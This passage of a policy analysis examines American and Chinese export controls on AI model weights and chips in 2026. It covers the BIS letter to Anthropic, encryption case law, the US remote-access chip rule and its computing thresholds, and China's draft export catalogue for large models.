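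The lab seems to have the better argument about the upload itself, since a letter issued under the EAR can't enlarge what the EAR cover. BIS could object that the lab's reading lets a company cancel an is-informed letter by doing what the letter was meant to prevent. That is a fair complaint about the policy, but a weak reading of the regulations. The lab's argument is much worse for anything it does before the upload. If it lets foreign engineers handle the weights, or gives a cloud company in Singapore an early copy so that the service is ready on launch day, it is releasing or exporting unpublished weights, and the letter would apply.

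In practice, the lab would probably comply. Anthropic did so within hours, although its order had a weaker legal basis. Waiting would delay a release by some weeks, but defying an order that proved valid would risk criminal penalties. BIS officials appear to understand this. Asked by a congressman whether the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Kessler was talking about labs that ignore an executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release. An American developer about to publish open weights would be wise to assume the remark covers them, although it didn't single them out.

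BIS would be on firmer ground if it amended the definition of "published". Mayer Brown suggests a milder step, which is to put models with worrying abilities into a temporary category of the control list, ECCN 0Y521, so that developers would at least know which models are covered. Listing alone wouldn't stop a publication, though, because the exclusion for published material applies to most listed technology too. Neither step would bind a Chinese lab that trains and publishes its model in China. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls only work at the right chokepoints. For American weights, the last chokepoint is just before the upload.

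### The encryption precedent

The United States has required licences for first publication before. In the 1990s it wrote rules specifically for encryption software, which defined "export" to include making the software available online to people abroad and kept it under control even after publication. Nobody has written equivalent rules for weights, which is another reason to doubt that the government could use an ordinary letter to require a licence for publishing them.

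In Daniel Bernstein's case over an encryption program, the appeals panel in 1999 objected mainly to how the licensing system worked. Officials could refuse a license for almost any reason, applicants had no firm deadline for a final answer, and courts couldn't review a refusal. The panel concluded that this made the system a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech.

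*Junger v. Daley*, the 2000 appeals decision, still stands, unlike the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. Commerce said that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but would need a licence to put the same code online. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that code also makes computers perform tasks, and that national security interests can outweigh the protection. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful, because the government had just changed the rules.

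From January 2000, the new rules let anyone post encryption source code publicly without waiting for approval, as long as they emailed the government the web address. In 2021 BIS dropped the email requirement, except for non-standard cryptography.

The precedent helps open-weight developers less than they might hope. The government claimed the power to license first publication, used it for years, and gave it up under pressure from courts and industry before any final ruling required it to. The relief was for source code, and published object code gets the same treatment only if the matching source code is public. Most open-weight developers keep back the training data and code that would be the nearest equivalent to source code.

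A notification rule for weights would be easy to write and would probably survive in court. But it would have done little for the officials who worried about Fable, because the government would have learned by email where the model was at about the time it became too late to stop anyone from copying it.

### Whether weights are speech

If BIS rewrote the definition of "published", the First Amendment would be the main remaining obstacle. No appeals court has settled whether weights are speech, and scholars disagree.

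*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which considers how courts might treat a licensing system for AI models, supports Rozenshtein's argument that weights mainly instruct machines. It concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare argues nearly the opposite, though it acknowledges that the point is contestable. It says language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" themselves because they are models of expressive activity, so the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between the two. It argues that a chatbot's opinion on the best Beatle isn't a message from one human to another, but that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

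The "pure speech" argument relies too heavily on what a model produces, which doesn't settle whether the file itself is speech. A printing press also produces speech, but an export licence for printing presses would raise a different question from a licence for newspapers. Still, a developer who publishes weights often also communicates something to other researchers, who study the file to learn how the model works. A judge could accept this and, following *Junger*, still uphold a restriction if the government proved a serious danger.

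How the government restricts publication might therefore matter more than whether weights are speech. The letter of 12 June fell far short of the *Bernstein* panel's standards. It applied "until further notice", and the members of Congress had to ask what criteria Commerce would use to lift it, how long a decision would take and who would make it. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the letter a prior restraint even though the model was hosted. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, although it's unclear whether weights are speech. That seems sensible for the government too. If weights turned out to be speech, a secret letter would be unlikely to survive in court, but a rule with published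 criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge would have a fair chance.

Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment finds unacceptably dangerous. But the company objected that this order didn't follow a transparent statutory process, and that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

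### The American off switch

Foreign governments instead saw a risk in relying on American AI. National Law Review reports that President Macron of France raised it at a lunch during the G7 summit in June, with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI present. He argued that Washington's ability to cut off access overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models. Semafor found European officials and other allies frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. The letter of 26 June probably added to this frustration, since the partners it cleared were American. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners.

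Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that the episode also pushed users towards models they can download. They describe four events that they say were not a coincidence. The Chinese lab Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the letter, and promoted it as a model that any business could run on its own hardware regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised a new model as free of export-control risk, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

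That is good evidence that sellers saw an opportunity, but much weaker evidence about buyers. Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the letter could at most have affected the release date and the sales pitch. The essay's usage figures show Chinese open-weight models gaining share on one platform since late 2024, long before the letter, and that trend has other obvious causes, including price. Graylin and Rosenwasser don't name a customer that left Anthropic for a downloaded model because of the shutdown. Showing an effect would require comparing what foreign customers used before and after 12 June, and separating the effect of the shutdown from that of a strong free model released the next day.

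They also overstate the effect on American labs' staff. They say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, and infer that a ban on foreign nationals would exclude most of the engineers. But that figure includes naturalised citizens and permanent residents, whom the letter didn't cover. The problem was real but smaller. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export rules because of the effect on business in the United States.

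Macron's argument doesn't depend on whether customers have already moved. A bank in Lyon that runs a downloaded model on its own machines would have been unaffected on 12 June, while one that relied on Fable lost it overnight. But if the bank rents the same open model from an American cloud company, Washington can still pressure that company. Downloading also secures only the version the bank already has, since the developer or its government can decide not to publish the next one.

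## Controlling chips instead of weights: the US rule of November 2026

No government can recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Khawam's argument about chokepoints starts from this loss of control. If a model is trained in China, the United States also can't intervene just before the upload. It can still try to limit a developer's access to what it needs to make the next model, above all computing power.

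Computing power also matters after a model is published, because running the model requires it. A company that wants to serve K3 to thousands of customers needs a lot of advanced hardware. Chip controls hardly restrict the use of small models, since people run them on ordinary computers.

### Putting the control in the chip

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026, not the LessWrong essay of nearly the same name), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for governing hardware. Gomes thinks restricting weights mostly moves the risk elsewhere. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so for most of the world, downloading an advanced model is the realistic way to have one. If governments block downloads, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and unaudited suppliers.

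Gomes would let weights circulate and put safeguards in the chips that train and run them. The main safeguard is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record, which an outsider can check, of what it is running. Chips could log training runs and limit the computing available to anyone who didn't attest. They could also confirm their location, which would help against smuggling.

This approach suits large training runs much better than the misuse that worries Gomes most. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for under 20 cents. A computing limit low enough to catch such fine-tuning would also catch nearly everything else people do with chips. Attestation would also not cover chips already sold without it, a transition problem that Gomes acknowledges.

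### What the rule requires

Gomes wants more people to have supervised computing power. The American government also chose to act on hardware, but it relies on paperwork, and its rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

Those companies haven't been able to buy the best American chips freely since 2022, and many rented them instead, especially in South-east Asia. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of the chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't say whether renting counted. The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

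Under the central provision, section 744.24, anyone who exports advanced chips or servers, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that the hardware is going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives, or will give, certain companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo.

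"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, but not if the system generates text, images or software, so a developer of language models can't use the exemption.

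Chips already installed in a data centre can need a licence too. If a data centre in Johor starts renting its chips to a Chinese lab, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, and the operator has to apply for a licence even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

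Separately, almost any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, though BIS's summary names only the other five countries. The same rule removed ECCN 4E091, so BIS stopped listing model weights on the same day it tightened controls on the hardware used to produce them.

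### Counting to 12 million

The unit is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the largest number of operations a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. NVIDIA's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,832. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum over all the chips in a group.

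Only the computing power that goes to the restricted companies counts, so a data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Moonshot and stay under the threshold. Two Chinese customers at the same site seem to count together. Sites also count together if they are "linked", and a digital link is enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked sites are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

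Suppose an operator with sites in Johor and Bangkok rents out racks that each hold 72 of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. National Law Review puts each rack's TPP at 3,888,000.

| Rented to Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H100 chips at one site | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 H100 chips at one site | 12,000,656 | Yes |
| Three B300 racks in Johor | 11,664,000 | No |
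| Two racks in Johor and two in Bangkok, run separately | 7,776,000 at each site | No |
| The same four racks, run as one pool | 15,552,000 | Yes |

The threshold is low for anyone training a leading model. At the rate assumed earlier, 758 chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. A lab below the threshold can still do useful experiments, fine-tune models or serve a modest number of users, but it can't train a competitor to the best American models in a reasonable time.

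### How a rule about chips reaches open models

The exclusion for published material doesn't help open-weight labs here, because BIS is licensing the hardware and doesn't need to claim that the weights are subject to the EAR. A Chinese lab needs the same chips whether it plans to give its model away or keep it secret. Several of the labs that rely most on rented foreign computing also publish their models. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, who puts Moonshot and Qwen's developer, Alibaba, in this group.

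The rule may also affect open developers who have nothing to do with China. BIS explains in the preamble that the rule covers indirect access, and one of its examples is a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the data centre while "providing" models to a Chinese company. A French developer might train a model on 5,000 rented chips in Norway and post the weights on Hugging Face, knowing that Chinese companies will download them. On a literal reading, that could count as providing the model to those companies, and the Norwegian data centre would then need an American licence. BIS was more likely thinking of a front company or a contract with a particular Chinese customer, and its argument would be weaker for a file offered to everybody. It is still worth clarifying this before the rule is final, because a cautious data centre might otherwise ask its customers whether they intend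 to publish their weights.

By contrast, a cloud company that runs a downloaded copy of K3 for Brazilian customers isn't obviously giving computing power to Moonshot. The company would still need a licence for new chips in Brazil, unless it were American.

### Are the Chinese models late?

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It hadn't done so by the 26th, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times). One of these people blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. The new rule could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

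The rule can't explain much of the missed date. It took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished, and it gave existing arrangements another 90 days. It may well explain a later delay, but that is still a forecast. Z.ai also kept releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an older model with 750 billion parameters.

Moonshot hasn't missed a release. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace K4 would be due in January 2027. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that K4 could slip to mid-2027, and that the gap between major releases could grow to twelve months or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot still has some of that computing, and BIS could grant some licences. The company is also looking for capacity in Europe, though the data-centre control applies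 there too.

There is better evidence that the rule changed Moonshot's plans. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company abandoned a contract for chips in an Indonesian data centre the week BIS announced the rule. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, where 15 percent is typical, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). This suggests that it could not easily find the capacity elsewhere. However, the chips were due to come online in 2027 at the earliest, so losing them can only affect future models.

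Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation hurts sooner than limiting remote computing. Developers use other models' answers mainly in the later training that refines a model between big releases, while limits on remote computing affect pretraining, the long first stage on which flagship models depend. That fits the dates, and it means the rule's effect should show mainly in the next generation of models. Even then, it will be hard to separate from the existing shortage of computing. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after K3 came out in July because demand was so high, and engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba say a lack of computing slowed them repeatedly over the past year, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

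### Evasion and Chinese chips

Because the rule depends on knowing one's customers, companies can try to evade it by hiding who they are. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that the Hindustan Times reprinted, that Chinese companies were already looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could rent through local firms with no obvious tie to China. American data centres attract them because chips installed there haven't been exported, so the rule doesn't cover renting them. Others will keep smuggling chips. Chinese companies have built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models.

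The counterargument is that a big training run is hard to hide. The same insiders think that the arrangements through local firms will be risky, that clusters large enough for training will be difficult to find, and that the smuggled chips fall far short of what Chinese labs need. A lab could rent 700 chips from each of ten operators who don't know about one another, but it would have to connect the chips to train one model on them, and the operators' sites might then count as linked data centres. Without connecting the chips, the lab could still use them to answer customers' questions or generate training data. The rule will therefore probably slow the training of new flagship models more than the use of existing ones.

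Another objection is that the rule helps Huawei. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors Chinese labs will increasingly need domestic chips. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If that works, Washington will have lost much of its leverage over the developers it most wants to slow. Supporters of the controls answer that Beijing decided long ago to do without American chips, so selling or renting them to China only gives it time to replace them.

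Both sides could be right over different periods. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. One of China's largest data centres, with many of these chips, has around 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one. Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen at first, and China to become less exposed to American restrictions later. If so, Chinese open-weight releases would be weaker or rarer in 2027, and after that the United States would be unable to delay them by restricting chips.

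### Costs in third countries, and the question of authority

Much of the burden falls on companies that are neither American nor Chinese. Bankers are reconsidering a plan to finance chips for Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that was going to serve ByteDance. NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters. The rule requires only a licence, so the halt goes further than the law, but local companies waiting for servers still can't get them. Their American-owned competitors are exempt from the country licence.

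Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) offers some reassurance to data-centre operators in allied countries, since the rule doesn't ban American chips there. BIS has a decent reason for choosing the South-east Asian countries, which became some of the largest importers of advanced chips just as sales to China fell. But the rule is harsh on places that Gomes would like to see run open models on their own hardware. BIS also warns that if governments tolerate evasion, it may restrict imports from their countries or lower their status in the American export-control system.

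It is doubtful that BIS had the power to do all this. As WilmerHale points out, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR". BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but hasn't become law. BIS now calls the rule a "logical extension" of its controls on selling the chips themselves.

That defence works well for new shipments, because a chip is a good that crosses a border and BIS has long required licences based on what a buyer will do with an item. It works less well when an operator in Johor who has owned the chips for two years signs a new customer. The chips don't move, and calling the new contract a "transfer" comes close to regulating the service. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. BIS may not need to win that argument, because it can refuse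 new chips to an operator that ignores BIS, and few data centres can do without new chips.

BIS has a weaker case about past exports. It says the 2023 rule always covered exports for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it invites those who broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deployments contestable, and National Law Review mocks them.

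## China's draft export catalogue and its fast licence for open-source releases

The American chip rule is meant to slow Chinese labs before they train a model. China's government can also act after training, just before a lab uploads the weights, because the labs and usually the weights are inside the country. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring an export licence for the weights of the largest and best Chinese models, but developers who want to publish those weights would get the licence more or less on request.

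### The catalogue and the dual-use list

The licence requirement would go into China's technology export catalogue, which lists technologies that are banned from export and those that need a licence. The ministries have kept this list since 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. Exporters of unlisted technology don't need a licence, but they must file the contract with the commerce ministry.

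Until now the catalogue has had little to do with AI models. The 2025 revision dropped traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added methods for extracting lithium and gallium and for making battery cathodes, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). Two entries from 2020 do concern AI, and Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, a guide for Chinese manufacturers, lists them as AI interactive interfaces and personalised recommendations based on data analysis. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms that year after Washington threatened to ban TikTok unless it gave up its American business. Any sale that included the recommendation algorithm then needed Beijing's permission.

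The catalogue's legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and regulations on importing and exporting technology. Both are separate from China's dual-use regime, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The dual-use list has its own statute, the Export Control Law, and covers goods and services as well as technology. From 29 December 2026, it will include some heavy walking robots and the software for training their AI systems, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026). A model that steers such robots could therefore need a dual-use licence even if it is too small for the catalogue.

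The two systems also differ on what an export is. Under the Export Control Law, a Chinese company exports a controlled item whenever it supplies the item to a foreign person, which resembles the American deemed-export rule. The ministry's test for the catalogue is whether restricted technology leaves China. A Beijing lab that let a French engineer on its staff work with its weights would therefore seem not to be exporting them under the catalogue. Whether a free upload counts is less clear, because the regulations cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation, and an upload may be none of these. The ministries evidently think it does, since they proposed a special licence for it.

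### What is proposed and what already applies

The proposal, Announcement 48 of 2026, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six AI entries under which the ministries would ban exports and 17 under which they would require a licence.

The six prohibited entries cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems; high-performance agents for those settings; models trained on the most sensitive Chinese data; and certain tools for checking whether media in cross-border data are synthetic. The restricted entries are much broader and include large models, agents that are not prohibited, chip design, techniques for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, tools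 that find software vulnerabilities, and translation of China's minority languages.

Nobody needs a licence under these entries yet. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries had issued no final version by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (1 December 2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (3 December 2026) both still describe a draft.

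A duty to register, however, has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register in the commerce ministry's online system, even if the export was already under way. Three events trigger the duty:

- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad
- licensing technology in China for use abroad, for which Jincheng Tongda & Neal give model weights as an example
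- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of technology in China.

The ministry can add others. According to ChinaTalk (2026), no earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim system like this, and the system is meant to give Beijing better data before it decides what to license.

National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that registration is a filing and needs no approval. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. So for now, a company that has registered can apparently export even technology from the prohibited group, unless another law forbids it. But the commerce ministry can temporarily ban exports of technology that isn't in the catalogue, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet.

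The trigger about foreign control has a recent precedent. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The commerce ministry reviewed the deal, and a security review led by the country's planning agency then reversed it. According to ChinaTalk, the new trigger in effect codifies that case, so a company could no longer take its technology out of Chinese jurisdiction by moving its legal home. This is probably the aim, but the interim filing couldn't have stopped Meta. Only the final catalogue would let the ministry refuse a licence, and it might do so well before any sale, when a start-up first tries to move its technology to Singapore. A foreign investor who buys a minority stake without gaining control wouldn't trigger registration.

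### Three tests for large models

A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests. The licence would cover its weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training), source code and architecture, and techniques for training it efficiently or running it faster.

One test is whether a model's training reached 10^26 operations, the figure the United States used in its 2025 control. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had done so, according to ChinaTalk, which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

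The second test is size, and some existing models already meet it. ChinaTalk lists four with at least two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. More will follow, including Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters.

A model can pass two trillion parameters and stay far below 10^26 operations because Chinese labs, which are short of chips, mostly use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at

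$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active at a time and $D$ is the number of text fragments, or tokens, in training. Going by its name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. It would reach 10^26 operations only after about 175 trillion tokens. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, seven trillion tokens would be enough. The American threshold on its own would therefore miss the models that the Chinese ministries care about. The weakness of counting parameters is that a developer chooses the number, and a lab that wants to avoid the licence could stop at 1.9 trillion.

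The third test is "global leading capability", which the draft defines as ranking in the world's top ten at the time of export. It accepts public rankings by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms. These may measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency "or others". The draft doesn't name a specific ranking, and different rankings order models differently.

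Usage is the measure most likely to bring smaller models under the licence requirement. The five most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in the week of 20 to 26 July 2026 were Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Tencent's Hy3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to UDN's *前九榜單剩輝達一家美廠！陸大模型周調用量達美國14倍 連13周超美*. All five are Chinese, and none is on ChinaTalk's list of models above two trillion parameters. If the ministries accept OpenRouter as a ranking, a cheap and popular model could need a licence even when a stronger but less popular one doesn't.

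A model that nobody outside the lab has used can't be in the top ten for usage, and it may have no public test results either, so a developer that posts the weights on the first day might escape the test. If the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, as Moonshot did with K3 for eleven days, the model has time to enter the rankings before its weights are released.

The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. Those defined by fixed numbers would stay listed until the ministry removed them, whereas a model drops out of the top ten automatically when better ones appear.

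### Models trained on sensitive data

Two further entries depend on a model's training data. China's data laws rank data by the damage a leak could do. Exposure of "core data" could gravely threaten political security, the economy or public order, while "important data" is a lower and broader category. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on core data to provide services, and would require a licence for those trained on important data.

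These entries have no minimum size. The Straits Times describes important data and the two-trillion threshold as parts of one condition, but Akin, National Law Review and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate. If they are separate, a small model trained on important data held by a power company could need a licence even when a much larger chatbot doesn't.

The important-data entry doesn't cover a model if the important data used to train it are lawfully available to the public. It also doesn't cover a model if those data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, they didn't substantially improve the model's ability to help develop core technology in the field concerned, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers. In a training set of 20 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is 20 billion tokens. Neither exemption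 helps a model that also meets one of the three tests for large models.

Nobody outside the labs can tell which existing models these entries would cover, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that exporters may need a licence for the weights even if the original data stays in China, because the ministries treat the model as a separate item to control.

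### How the draft treats openness

The ministries would exempt AI technology from the controls once it has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. The exemption would apply to all 23 AI entries, including the prohibited ones. Kimi K3's weights would therefore be free to circulate, as would private copies that foreign companies downloaded earlier. Shivam (2026) makes the same point about Indian businesses that already run DeepSeek or Qwen in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The controls would still cover Moonshot's training code for K3, which is unpublished.

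This exclusion doesn't cover a first release, because the technology isn't public until the developer releases it. Under American law, a lab can argue that the upload itself takes its weights outside the regulations. The Chinese draft avoids this gap by requiring a licence before the upload.

For restricted technology, the commerce ministry promises automatic licensing and similar help for open-source releases, in questions and answers that ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reprints in full. The same treatment would apply to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The spokesperson said this would "basically" let exports go out as soon as the exporter files. The help would not extend to prohibited technology, such as a model trained on core data,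 which a lab could not release.

Open releases need a special licence partly because the ordinary one is designed for exports with a buyer. The ordinary process has two steps, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent, before any serious negotiation with the foreign party, and the authorities have 30 business days to decide. After the parties sign a contract, the exporter applies for the licence, which takes up to 15 more business days. A developer who releases a model openly has nobody to negotiate with and no contract to submit. The interim registration form already has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects is meant for open-source releases.

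It isn't clear how the automatic licence would work. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, found no existing automatic licensing procedure for technology exports. Chinese law provides for automatic licences on goods when the government wants to monitor trade in them, and importers of such goods usually wait ten working days. A similar wait would make little difference to most releases. For example, if Moonshot had applied on the day it began hosting K3, a wait of ten working days would have delayed the release of the weights by about three days.

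The ministries also haven't defined "open source". If they used the strict meaning, none of the 40 leading downloadable models that RedMonk classified would qualify, and K3's licence would clearly fail because it requires a separate agreement for big resellers. They almost certainly mean something looser, because Chinese officials and companies routinely call models like K3 open source. But the ministries will have to specify in the final text how many conditions a developer can attach to its weights and still count as publishing them.

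Foreign customers may use a restricted model through an API (a connection between programs), an app, a website or rented software without this counting as an export of the model. "Lightweight" installation on a customer's own device doesn't count either, but installing the full model abroad does. The ministry's answer mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a company could offer a prohibited one to foreigners over an API.

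### One model, eight ways abroad

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou has finished training a two-trillion-parameter model in China, without using core or important data, and hasn't published anything about it. The table shows how the draft, once final, would apply to this model.

| What the lab or its customers do | What leaves China | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use the model through an API run from China | Answers | No licence |
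| The lab puts a small compressed version on foreign customers' phones | Reduced weights | No licence, if the version counts as "lightweight" |
| The lab posts the full weights on Hugging Face | Full weights, to anyone | Automatic licence before the upload |
| A Brazilian cloud company downloads the posted weights and sells access | The same public weights | No licence |
| The lab installs unpublished weights in its own data centre in Malaysia | Full weights, which the lab still holds | Licence, possibly automatic |
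| The lab sends unpublished weights to a German bank | Full weights, to one customer | Ordinary licence |
| After the release, the lab sends its private training code to a foreign partner | Unpublished know-how | Ordinary licence, or automatic if it counts as joint research |
| A foreign company buys the lab | Control of the technology | Licence, as ChinaTalk reads the draft |

Supplying the model to the German bank could take nine weeks of official time, plus the negotiations in between, while releasing the same weights to the whole world could take a few days. As under the American control of 2025, the lab can get around the delay by publishing the model first, after which the bank can install it without any licence. This doesn't work if the bank wants a version that the lab has customised privately, since those weights aren't public.

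Foreign cloud companies could have trouble offering a model on its launch date, because the lab would need an ordinary licence to send them a copy for testing before release. According to Shivam, Colville told the South China Morning Post that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese labs and global cloud companies.

The ministry offers automatic licences for a company's "own cloud" overseas because it considers the risks there easier to control. Chinese labs often rent their foreign computing, however, and the ministry hasn't said whether a rented data centre would qualify. The export controls would apply even if foreign users received only the model's answers, because the weights themselves would have left China.

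If the lab trained the model in Malaysia from the start, the weights would never have been in China. Under the ministry's test, they would seem to need no licence, although the source code that the lab sent to Malaysia for the training would need one. The United States tried to close this kind of gap in 2025 by claiming authority over weights because of the chips that produced them, but the Chinese draft has no equivalent provision.

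### The first weeks

An early test came on 20 October, four days after the announcement, when DeepSeek released DeepInfer, an open-source system that runs AI models faster and more cheaply. The draft lists techniques for accelerating inference among a large model's core technology, so it could apply to DeepInfer even though DeepInfer isn't a model. Colville notes that DeepInfer supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the most-used model on OpenRouter, so DeepInfer may well fall under the top-ten test.

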